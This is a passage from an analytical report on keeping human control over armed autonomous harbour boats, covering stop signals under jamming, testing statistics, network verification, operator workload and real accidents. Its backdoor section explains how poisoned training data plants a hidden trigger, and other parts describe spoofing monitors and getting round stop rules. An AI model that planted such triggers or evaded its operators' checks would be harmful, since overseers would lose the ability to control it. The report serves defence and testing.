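Letting a boat finish its task after the link is lost is safest when its permission expires soon. An approval to ram one particular vessel might last twenty seconds, whereas an order to "stop all intruders tonight" would leave the boat choosing targets for hours. If the link returns after an approval has expired, the boat should request new approval before acting.

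StrategyPage notes that some drones can also home in on the source of the jamming. A drone that automatically attacked the nearest jammer after losing its link could kill the soldiers it was supposed to support. Jajcay reports that Ukrainian soldiers and vehicles often carried small jammers and switched them on when they heard any drone, without waiting to find out whose it was.

### How many missed signals should stop a boat

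A boat also needs a rule for deciding when it has lost the link. Suppose the console sends each boat a signed signal, called a heartbeat, once a second to show that the link still works. Suppose also that ordinary interference destroys 30% of heartbeats at random, and that the boat stops after missing k in a row.

A needless stop requires one received signal followed by k losses. If p is the chance of losing each signal, the average number of needless stops per second is

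(1 − p) × pᵏ.

For p = 0.3 and k = 5, this is 0.7 × 0.00243, or about 0.0017 stops a second, which is about six an hour. The distances below assume a boat that travels at 15 metres a second and needs 45 metres to stop.

| Missed signals before stopping (k) | Needless stops per boat | Time without control | Distance travelled before the boat halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 an hour | 3 seconds | 90 m |
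| 5 | 6 an hour | 5 seconds | 120 m |
| 7 | One every 1.8 hours | 7 seconds | 150 m |
| 10 | One every 67 hours | 10 seconds | 195 m |
| 15 | One every 3 years | 15 seconds | 270 m |

Each extra signal cuts needless stops by about two-thirds but lets the boat travel another 15 metres. None of these settings meets the navy's 60-metre stopping requirement if jamming begins just as the operator presses "stop".

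Sending ten heartbeats a second appears to solve the problem. The boat could then wait for ten missed heartbeats, which takes one second, and halt within 60 metres. It would stop needlessly about once every 6.7 hours.

This calculation works only if each loss is independent of the one before. A ferry passing between a boat and the shore antenna might block the signal for a second and a half, and the boat would miss fifteen heartbeats in a row. Independent losses would cause such a gap about once in 115 days, but the ferry could cause one on every crossing. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't help, because the boat misses more of them during the same gap.

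Jamming breaks the assumption that heartbeats are lost independently. Suppose an enemy blocks every signal for 18 seconds in every minute. The average loss is still 30%, but with one heartbeat a second, a boat set to stop after 10 missed heartbeats in a row (k = 10) now stops once a minute instead of once every 67 hours, about 4,000 times as often. Doubling k from 5 to 10 doesn't help here, because a boat set to k = 5 also stops once a minute.

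An enemy who knows the setting can also keep a boat from stopping. If the enemy blocks nine signals in a row and lets every tenth one through, the operator has almost no control, but the count of missed signals never reaches ten. A second rule could catch this by stopping the boat when fewer than ten of the last thirty signals have arrived. At 30% random loss, that rule would stop a boat by chance less than once a day.

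Engineers therefore need to measure how long signal gaps last in the real harbour, as well as the average share of signals lost. They can also match the delay to how disruptive each response is. With one heartbeat a second, a boat could lock its gun after three missed signals and unlock it when the next one arrived. Random losses would lock the gun nearly 70 times an hour, but the gun would be unavailable only 2.7% of the time. The boat could wait for ten missed signals before holding position, and for ten minutes before going home. If the boats left one at a time, a short burst of jamming could not send them all away from the harbour mouth.

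### Stopping on a signal or on silence

The flight termination receivers on test ranges act when a signal arrives, while a heartbeat timer acts when a signal stops. An enemy can therefore trigger the timer by jamming the link, but has to forge a signal to trigger a receiver.

| Design | To make the boat stop, an enemy must | To prevent it from stopping, an enemy must |
|---|---|---|
| The boat stops when it receives an order | Forge the order | Block the real order |
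| The boat stops when its heartbeat ends | Block the heartbeat | Forge the heartbeat |

A design that acts on a signal must therefore resist forgery to avoid false stops, while one that acts on silence must resist blocking. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make a similar comparison for devices that would limit a state's weapons or punish it for striking first. They observe that jamming is often enough to fake the absence of a signal, and that it may be easier than forging an authenticated message. They add that the reverse can be true of physical sensors. For example, it is easier to imitate a warship on radar, using a raft with a reflector, than to hide a real one.

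For the harbour boats, combining the two designs gives the best protection against a boat that won't stop. The boat then halts if it receives a stop order or loses the heartbeat, so an enemy who wants to keep it moving has to both block the order and forge the heartbeat. Authentication makes the heartbeat very hard to forge. The drawback is that anyone with a strong enough jammer can halt the boats.

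But the harbour boats should never treat silence as permission to fire, the way the drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment did. If they fire only while they keep receiving a signed approval, an intruder might get past by jamming them. The navy would therefore need another defence, such as a crewed patrol boat, against attacks that must not get through.

### Drone boats that idled, ran off and collided

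Several failures like these happened during US Navy exercises off California in 2025, without any reported enemy jamming. It is unclear whether neural networks were steering any of the boats, but a learned controller would need the same protections.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled. Crews worked overnight and towed boats ashore until nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, even though stopping is a cautious response to a fault. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force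 and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected. Anduril responded to the coverage by writing that "we do fail … a lot", while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

On 23 June a drone boat under tow capsized its support boat and threw the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation had found that an "inadvertent command" started the engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message disabling the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode.

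Once in that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and overturned the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. Then it turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain put his own boat between them. The organisers later added a physical button to block such accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently.

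A third failure followed in July, when one drone boat stalled. Videos obtained by Reuters show another boat hitting its side and vaulting over its deck while officials tried to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this collision and the June accident involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. That explanation comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy does not appear to have published a full investigation of either accident.

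If the source is right, a boat's computers can lose contact with each other while its radio still works. The harbour boats therefore need a heartbeat signal between the learned controller and the program that runs the engine, as well as one from shore. A boat that stops should also broadcast its position and show a warning light, and the other five should steer around it even if its broadcast fails.

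A heartbeat timer would not have prevented the June accident, because the link was working and the message came from a real operator. The towboat captain needed his own way to stop the drone, such as a hand-held transmitter with a stop-only key.

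## Testing before use and after each update

The drone-boat accidents off California happened during exercises, which armed forces hold partly to find such faults before a war. Most trials end without an accident, though, and the harbour navy has to decide how much it can conclude from a run of successes about the safety of armed boats that will pass ferries.

### What a run of clean trials shows

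Suppose testers send a boat 60 stop orders and it obeys every one. If the boat's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can ask which failure rate would make such a clean run a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3 divided by n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure in those trials would have been more than 95%.

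| Trials in a row without failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A boat could pass sixty trials without a failure and still ignore almost one stop order in twenty. To claim that a boat obeys 99.9% of orders, the navy needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 trials if one fails. Even a boat that meets the requirement that none of 10,000 forged orders affects it could be vulnerable to three in every 10,000.

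At five minutes each, 2,995 stop trials take about 250 hours, or 42 hours for each of the six boats. Because all six carry the same weights, testers can pool the results to judge the network, but not to judge faults specific to one boat, such as a worn engine or a loose antenna.

The bound also assumes that the supplier reports every trial. A boat that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 trials in a row. If the supplier runs ten batches of 60 and shows the navy only the best one, the chance that at least one batch is perfect rises to 38%. The test can also reject a boat that meets the navy's requirement. A boat that fails only once in 10,000 orders, ten times better than the navy requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

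### Fog and enemies

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose 60 of 3,000 trials took place in fog. A boat that fails in 5% of foggy trials and never in clear weather would average a 0.1% failure rate, which meets the navy's requirement that it obey 99.9% of orders. In a week of constant fog, it would fail 5% of the time, fifty times the average rate.

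Testers could run 2,995 trials in fog alone. Covering every combination of fog, night, jamming, heavy traffic and a strong tide, each present or absent, would take 95,840 trials, because there are 32 combinations and each needs 2,995. Running many trials also doesn't make them independent. Three thousand stops on one calm afternoon, with the same ferry in the same place, mostly repeat one trial.

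An enemy also undermines the calculation, because the bound assumes that cases arise by chance. A boat might fail in only one situation in a million, but an enemy who finds that situation can stage it every night. The program trained against KataGo kept winning at Go in the same way.

Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, imagine a tank brigade whose vision system mistakes the flashes of enemy grenades for cannon fire. The crews fire on comrades two miles away and kill six. The two RAND researchers adapted the story from a real event that did not involve computer vision. A test team that had not thought of grenades would not have tested for this mistake, however many trials it ran.

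### Simulators and red teams

A simulator can complete far more runs than live trials can. Three million runs without a failure put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, but only for the simulated harbour. If the simulator's boats brake better than real ones, every run contains the same error, and more runs won't reveal it.

Live trials can therefore be more useful as a check on the simulator than as a separate count of results. If the simulator predicts that a boat will stop in 52.5 metres and the real boat takes 58, engineers know what to correct. They can also repeat live the simulated runs with the narrowest margins, where a small modelling error would turn a near miss into a collision.

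A red team searches for failures instead of estimating how often they occur. Its report has little value without a record of the team's effort, since "no weakness found" could follow an afternoon's work by two people or three months' work by ten people with a copy of the system's weights.

Two teams that test a system separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. This method, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. Some are much harder to find, so the true number left is probably higher.

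### What a proof about a network covers

A mathematical proof can cover every case in a range, including the ones an enemy would choose. Engineers state a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to show that

f_w(s) is in Y for every s in X.

The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in X that gives an output outside Y), or no answer if it runs out of time.

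A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output. The designers want proof that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges proves only that the output is at most 2. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. In each half, one of the units is always 0, so the output can't exceed 1, which is below the limit. Larger networks can need far more splits. The harbour controller has 512 such units, so in the worst case a verifier would have to consider 2⁵¹² combinations of units switched on and off. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them.

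Researchers have used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, to measure their progress. Its table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small networks to approximate it. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 stored numbers. It takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. For example, a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

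Guy Katz and colleagues published proofs about the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, using a method called Reluplex. Some of the early checks took days and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

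The competition's best verifier settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track. Results varied widely between types of network.

| Networks | Stored numbers in each | Inputs that vary | Questions the best verifier settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predictions for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
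| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Recognition of indoor objects from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Recognition of 200 kinds of object in small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image recognition, with many questions chosen for difficulty | Not listed | Not listed | 38 of 60 |

Verifiers can therefore handle some networks with tens of millions of stored numbers if few inputs vary or the variation is small. In the indoor recognition test, the proofs cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than engine vibration moves a camera on a boat.

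The harbour controller, with 82,436 weights, is well within the range of sizes. A verifier could probably show that small errors in the position reading never cause a sudden turn. But a property covering every possible arrangement of the launch, ferries, intruders and other boats would let all 60 inputs vary widely, so the verifier might well run out of time.

A proof about a single action also doesn't show where a series of actions will take the boat. For that, the verifier needs a model of the boat's motion as well as the network. In the competition, two verifiers settled all 80 questions about whether a learned controller would keep a quadrotor stable, but a small network represented the aircraft's physics. Every proof also takes the readings as given. If false satellite signals shift the boat's measured position by 100 metres, the proof remains valid, but the network is responding correctly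 to the wrong position.

Verifiers make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winning verifier, in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and 94 from the fourth-placed one. They hope verifiers will eventually have to output proofs that another program can check. Until then, a navy can run two verifiers built by different teams and investigate any disagreement.

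### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. DARPA reported that learned controllers flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that period. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, but DARPA did not publish who won. Safety pilots on board could take back control with a switch, and according to DARPA they never needed to during the dogfights.

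In May 2024 the aircraft carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles an hour while its software pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The Air Force trusted the aircraft and its safety pilot enough to put him aboard, but his ride added only one more flight to the evidence.

Twenty-one trials of a single version without a failure would put an upper limit of 13% on the failure rate. The X-62A flights don't support even that figure, because the software kept changing between them. They are much better evidence that engineers can correct flight software quickly while keeping the aircraft safe.

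*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A had not yet flown with real combat sensors, in contested conditions or against uncooperative opponents. It also reports that one team trained a new type of network and flew it within six months.

The Air Force has since tested an AI agent with live sensor data. In April 2026 the agent steered the X-62A towards a T-38 jet using data from an infrared pod. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. People were still on board, and a photo caption in Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* names two for a flight on 16 April.

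If all 27 attempts succeeded with unchanged software, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5%. If intercepts on the same flight are too similar to count separately, there were only eight independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 31%. Lockheed Martin does not state how many intercepts the agent attempted or whether the crew ever took over. Both facts would matter more to a buyer than the number of successes.

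In parallel tests that month, the school tried out safety rules that keep an aircraft within limits its users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. It also installed an agent from an outside supplier. More evidence will soon follow, because the Air Force has begun testing other F-16s that AI agents can fly (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

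### Backdoors and poisoned training data

All these tests look for mistakes. A backdoor is a planted behaviour, and whoever planted it wants the network to pass its tests.

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Suppose the navy trains its recognition network on 100,000 photographs, and someone at a subcontractor adds 1,000 pictures of attack craft with a small yellow diamond on the hull, each labelled "pilot launch". Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the labels it was shown, so it learns to recognise attack craft but also to treat a yellow diamond as the mark of a friend. In reinforcement learning, someone with access to the simulator could plant a similar backdoor by adding points whenever a boat turns away from the diamond.

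Ordinary tests miss this because their pictures contain no yellow diamonds. Adding more random tests hardly helps. If a trigger requires each of three controller readings to fall within a particular hundredth of its range, it will occur by chance about once in a million situations. In 2,995 random trials, testers would have a 0.3% chance of seeing it even once, while the enemy could produce it at will.

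IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, ran a programme called TrojAI to find such backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished networks, since many buyers never see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods of detection.

In weight analysis, inspectors look for signs of a backdoor in the statistics of a network's weights, without running the network. The method is fast and works best on small networks, when inspectors have both clean and infected networks for comparison. In large networks, a backdoor's effect on these statistics is too faint to detect.

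Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour. An inspector picks an output, such as "pilot launch", and searches for the smallest change δ that makes the network give this output for almost any picture:

minimise the size of δ, subject to f_w(s + δ) = "pilot launch" for nearly all s.

A clean network should need a large change to the images before it labels every vessel a pilot launch. If a patch the size of a yellow diamond is enough, the inspector has probably found a trigger. The search takes much more computing, because the inspector has to repeat it for each suspicious output and each kind of trigger. But Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the networks grew.

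Neither method can prove that a network is free of backdoors. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams significant work, so a navy can't assume that a detector for camera networks would also work on a steering network. Removing a backdoor without damaging the rest of the network remains an unsolved problem. Repairs can weaken the backdoor, but nobody can be certain that it is completely gone. A navy that finds one should therefore discard the network and train a new one on data it has checked.

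The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A network that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Similarly, the harbour network might learn that any vessel beside the ferry berths is friendly, and an enemy who discovered this could use it just like a planted trigger. Searching for triggers is therefore worthwhile even when the navy trusts every supplier.

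Hard limits outside the network are a useful second defence. An interlock that blocks shots towards the pilot launch works whether or not the network has a backdoor. However, it wouldn't make a boat stop an attack craft that the network had mislabelled as the launch.

### What retraining can undo

Suppose the boats perform badly in winter fog, and engineers retrain the network on foggy runs. The weights that govern behaviour in fog also affect behaviour in other conditions, so the new training can make the boats worse at something they did well before. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the old runs with the new ones reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

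An update can raise a network's average score and still break cases that used to work. If the old network passes 9,700 of 10,000 simulated cases and the new one passes 9,850, the new one may have fixed 250 old failures and broken 100 cases that the old one passed. If a stop beside the ferry berths is among those 100, the update is dangerous. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case, which is called regression testing. They should also keep some cases hidden from the people who do the retraining, since a network trained on the test cases will pass them even if it can't handle similar ones.

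How much the navy has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still counts | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Trials of everything outside the network, such as authentication, the gun interlock and a stop order that cuts the engine directly | All simulated cases, proofs about the network, the search for backdoors, and live trials of steering and recognition |
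| New camera or radar | Trials of the command link and the engine | Recognition and deception tests, in each kind of weather |
| New engine or heavier load | Tests of recognition and authentication | Stopping distances, the monitor's settings, and simulations that depend on braking |
| Same boats in another harbour | Proofs about the network and tests of the cryptography | Simulated traffic, charted limits, and measurements of gaps in the radio signal |

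This is a strong reason to keep the stop order outside the network. The 2,995 stop trials have to be repeated after every retraining if the order passes through the network, but not if it cuts the engine directly.

Proofs are fairly quick to repeat. At 116 seconds each, all 186 ACAS Xu questions take at most six hours of computing. Lengthy live trials are the main obstacle. If each trial is a complete six-hour patrol, six boats working day and night need 125 days to finish 2,995 of them. A navy that retrained its network every four weeks would never finish the trials for any version, so it would have to rely on simulation for most of its evidence about whole patrols.

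### Signatures, records and frozen weights

The navy also has to make sure that the boats run the version it tested. The developer can digitally sign each file of weights, and the boat can check the signature before loading the file. If someone alters even one of the 82,436 weights on the way, the check fails.

A signature proves where the file came from, but it doesn't prove that the network works well. If someone poisoned the training data before the developer signed the file, the boat will still load the backdoor. Old versions also carry valid signatures, so an enemy could try to reinstall one with a known weakness. Boats can reject any version number lower than their current one, unless a return to the previous version has been separately authorised after a bad update.

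Version records link each set of weights to its training data, code and test results. If the navy learns in March that a supplier poisoned a set of photographs in October, it can use the records to find which boats carry networks trained on that set. After an accident, investigators can load the exact weights into a simulator and replay what happened. They could not rely on a poor record, or on one that the developer could quietly edit, so a second organisation should hold a copy.

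The Pentagon now requires something similar for software that AI helps to write. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The department's components must also verify how each AI-enabled capability performs before deployment and monitor it continuously in operation. The record-keeping rule concerns AI as a programmer's tool, so it may not cover the training data of a weapon's own network, though extending it to do so would be a small step.

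Freezing the weights between updates makes all this possible. If each boat went on learning at sea, its weights would no longer match any signed file after the first adjustment. For systems that learn in use, Waltzman and Szayna would require continuous testing during operation and regular checks by a person. On a small boat, such tests would use computing power that the mission also needs, and the boat would need a safe way to respond when it failed one.

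Freezing the network leaves any known fault in service until the next update. The navy can shorten the wait by running a new version in shadow mode, in which the new network receives live readings and proposes actions while the old network steers. Engineers then examine the cases where the two networks' choices differ. Because the boat never carries out the new network's proposals, engineers can't see what would have happened if it had. One boat could therefore use the new version for a week, with a crewed boat nearby, before the other five receive it.

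### The pressure to field faster

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of systems that detect or bring down hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov, the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use case unless a material change creates a new risk. They must use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation. If no answer comes within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office.

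The memo covers counter-drone systems, not armed boats, but similar rules could spread. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a Pentagon statement that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the changes affected which lawyers handle reviews, and that officials must still record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

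There is a good case for much of this. If the Army has completed 3,000 clean trials of a system, 3,000 identical trials by the Navy would only lower the bound from 0.1% to 0.05%. The Navy would learn more by using the time to test the system in salt spray, near ship radars and on a rolling deck. The memo also makes a joint task force the store for technical data and hazard assessments (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*), so when one service finds a fault, the others could learn of it sooner.

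Delaying a system for review can also do more harm than the review prevents. Suppose one hostile drone a month reaches a base, and a new system would stop half of them. A three-month review then lets 1.5 more drones through on average. Suppose also that the review has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would bring down a friendly aircraft, and that this loss is as bad as 20 drone attacks. On average, the review then prevents harm equal to one attack, so the base is better off without it. If the loss were as bad as 100 attacks, the review would prevent harm equal to five, and the base should wait.

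The term "material change" is hard to apply to learned systems. A supplier could describe a retrained network as the same configuration because it runs on the same computer, in the same weapon, for the same purpose, even though every weight may be different. Counting the changed weights doesn't settle the question, because a small adjustment can add a backdoor while a large one may barely affect the network's behavior. Reviewers can find out whether new weights create a new risk only by testing them, so they can't make testing depend on whether there is a new risk.

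A workable reading of the rule would count any new weights as a change that requires the automatic tests, which take hours, but require a full review only for versions that fail a test or behave differently near people. This would fit Directive 3000.09, which calls for regression tests after software changes. An official who must justify every refusal to a higher office, but not every approval, has a reason to approve in doubtful cases. Requiring a signed list of the tests behind each approval would offset that incentive and take little time.

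The September software instruction is stricter in one respect. MeriTalk reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and that teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified. This rule works for code, which a programmer can read line by line. If officials applied it to retrained weights, the reviewer would have 82,436 new numbers to check, and approval would be meaningless unless the reviewer based it on test results instead.

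Supporters of fast deployment also argue that combat is the best test. In a letter of 19 October, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems Project Agincourt expands, according to MeriTalk. Combat does provide an enemy who is trying to win, which no test range can. A force that waits for perfect evidence may also field a network trained against outdated jamming.

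Combat is a poor way to measure rare failures. A drone that vanishes near the front leaves no record of whether jamming, gunfire or its own network brought it down, and commanders hear more about the drones that hit their targets. Even ten successful missions in a row are consistent with a failure rate of 26%. Testing in combat also puts friendly troops at risk of attack because of a fault that a simulator might have found in an afternoon.

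## Noticing a loss of control during a mission

Boats that pass every test can still go wrong at sea, because an enemy may find a weakness the testers missed, or the harbour may change. The operator must then notice the problem from shore, often within a minute or two, even though most of the information on the console comes from the boats themselves.

### What the operator can observe

| What the operator sees | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
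|---|---|---|
| The boat acknowledges an order | The order reached the boat's radio and carried a valid tag | The network may ignore the order |
| The boat reports its position | Where its own instruments place it | False satellite signals may have shifted the position |
| The boat reports what it is pursuing | Which target or planned path its software has recorded | The network may be doing something else |
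| The boat reports a change of course after an order | Its instruments registered a turn | Faulty instruments or altered software could report a turn that never happened |
| Shore radar or a lookout sees the change | The boat really turned | It might have turned then anyway |

An acknowledgement is weak evidence of control because the radio software can send one before the order reaches the learned controller. A boat whose controller no longer responds to orders could therefore still acknowledge every one. Designers can get better evidence by having the boat send separate messages when it receives an order, starts to carry it out and finishes, but all three messages still come from the boat itself.

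Reported intent is harder to interpret with a learned controller than with ordinary software, because a label such as "pursuing contact 4" may come from a separate program that infers the purpose from the boat's movements. A planned path is easier to check, because the console can compare the boat's predicted position in ten seconds with the radar track ten seconds later. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) treats this kind of predictability as a requirement, alongside the ability to observe and direct a weapon.

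Shore radar, a camera on the breakwater or the crew of a patrol boat can provide better evidence because their independent view of the boat doesn't pass through its receiver or software. The console has to keep that view separate from the boat's own report. If the console draws one symbol at the average of the radar position and the reported position, a false report moves the symbol and hides half the disagreement.

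The operator also has to order something the boat would not have done anyway. If the boat is already heading north, the operator learns nothing by ordering it to continue north. A short test order, such as a 20-degree turn to port, is more useful. Suppose a boat on patrol makes such a turn by itself in 5% of the intervals in which the operator might check for one. A boat that ignored its orders would then pass one test by chance 5% of the time, and two independent tests 0.25% of the time. These tests can catch a dead link or an unresponsive network. They are much weaker against an enemy who has taken over a boat, since the enemy can let it obey harmless orders until an important one arrives.

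### Three wrong responses in fifty

Even a healthy boat sometimes responds late or wrongly, perhaps because a ferry blocks the signal or a wave slows a turn. Suppose this normally happens with 1% of orders. In 50 orders, the chance of three or more such responses is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ − 1,225 × 0.01² × 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.014.

The three subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two bad responses, and 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two orders out of 50. Three or more bad responses would therefore occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so seeing that many is reason to investigate.

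A boat can respond badly to three of 50 orders without having a fault. If each of the six boats receives 50 orders during a patrol, at least one will reach three bad responses in about 8% of patrols even when all six are working properly. Suppose that on any patrol, one boat in a thousand has a fault that raises its rate of bad responses to 10%. Only about 6% of warnings triggered by three bad responses would then come from such a fault. A console that rechecks the last 50 orders after each new one will give more false warnings, because each check is another chance for three bad responses to appear by luck.

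The rule also misses some faults. A batch of 50 orders will trigger a warning 89% of the time if the rate of bad responses rises to 10%, but only 46% of the time if it rises to 5%. Some failures, such as firing after a "hold fire" order, are so serious that a single one is reason enough to take a boat out of service.

The pattern of failures can point to a cause. If all six boats respond late at once, the operator should suspect jamming or the shore transmitter. If only one boat responds late, the fault is more likely in that boat. If all six respond promptly but wrongly, the operator should suspect something they share, such as the network's weights or the console. The console should keep the tally automatically, recording each order, the time of each response and the radar track, because an operator busy with an intruder will not remember how a boat behaved an hour earlier.

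### How long the operator has

Suppose radar detects an intruder 3 kilometres away, closing at 20 metres a second. The operator has 150 seconds before it arrives. If six such alerts appear at once and each needs a separate decision, the operator has 25 seconds for each. An operator who handles them in turn reaches the last alert after 125 seconds, when the intruder that triggered it is 500 metres away.

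In practice, the operator has less time than this. If the navy needs every decision before an intruder comes within 500 metres, the operator has to make all six in 125 seconds. If the operator also needs five seconds to find each contact and recall what the nearby boat was doing, 95 seconds remain, or about 16 per decision. In that time the operator might glance at one camera image, but probably couldn't call the patrol boat to ask what its crew can see.

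Some of those alerts may come from several boats seeing the same intruder. Merging them would save the operator most of the 150 seconds. But if the software merges alerts for two vessels that are close together, it hides one of them, so the operator needs a way to split a merged alert.

Experiments give some idea of how many weapons one person can supervise. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three measures, and participants were less aware of what was happening. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

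The harbour navy can apply that threshold to its own boats. On a quiet night, each boat might need ten seconds of attention every two minutes, so six boats would keep one operator busy half the time. During an attack, each might need 30 seconds, so six boats would need 180 seconds of attention every two minutes. One operator could then supervise only two boats and stay below 70%, so the navy would need three operators during an attack and one for the rest of the night. Two boats per operator may still be too many, because the Navy participants were redirecting missiles with a mostly known purpose, which may be easier than judging whether a learned controller has gone wrong.

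### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence missile system. In its automatic mode, it fires at whatever its computer classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and shot it down, killing both crew members. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led a study of the shootdowns for the Army. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes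 that the situation left less than ten seconds for the decision.

Several safeguards had failed together. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge from friendly forces, was not working. The Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry, as summarised in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, also blamed the broad criteria Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. FlightGlobal reports that the battery's operators were newly trained and that parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. The inquiry's findings, as reproduced in the discussion thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, add that the battery had no voice or data link to its battalion headquarters, which may have made some IFF codes harder to obtain. They also suggest that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft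 if its crew had held their fire.

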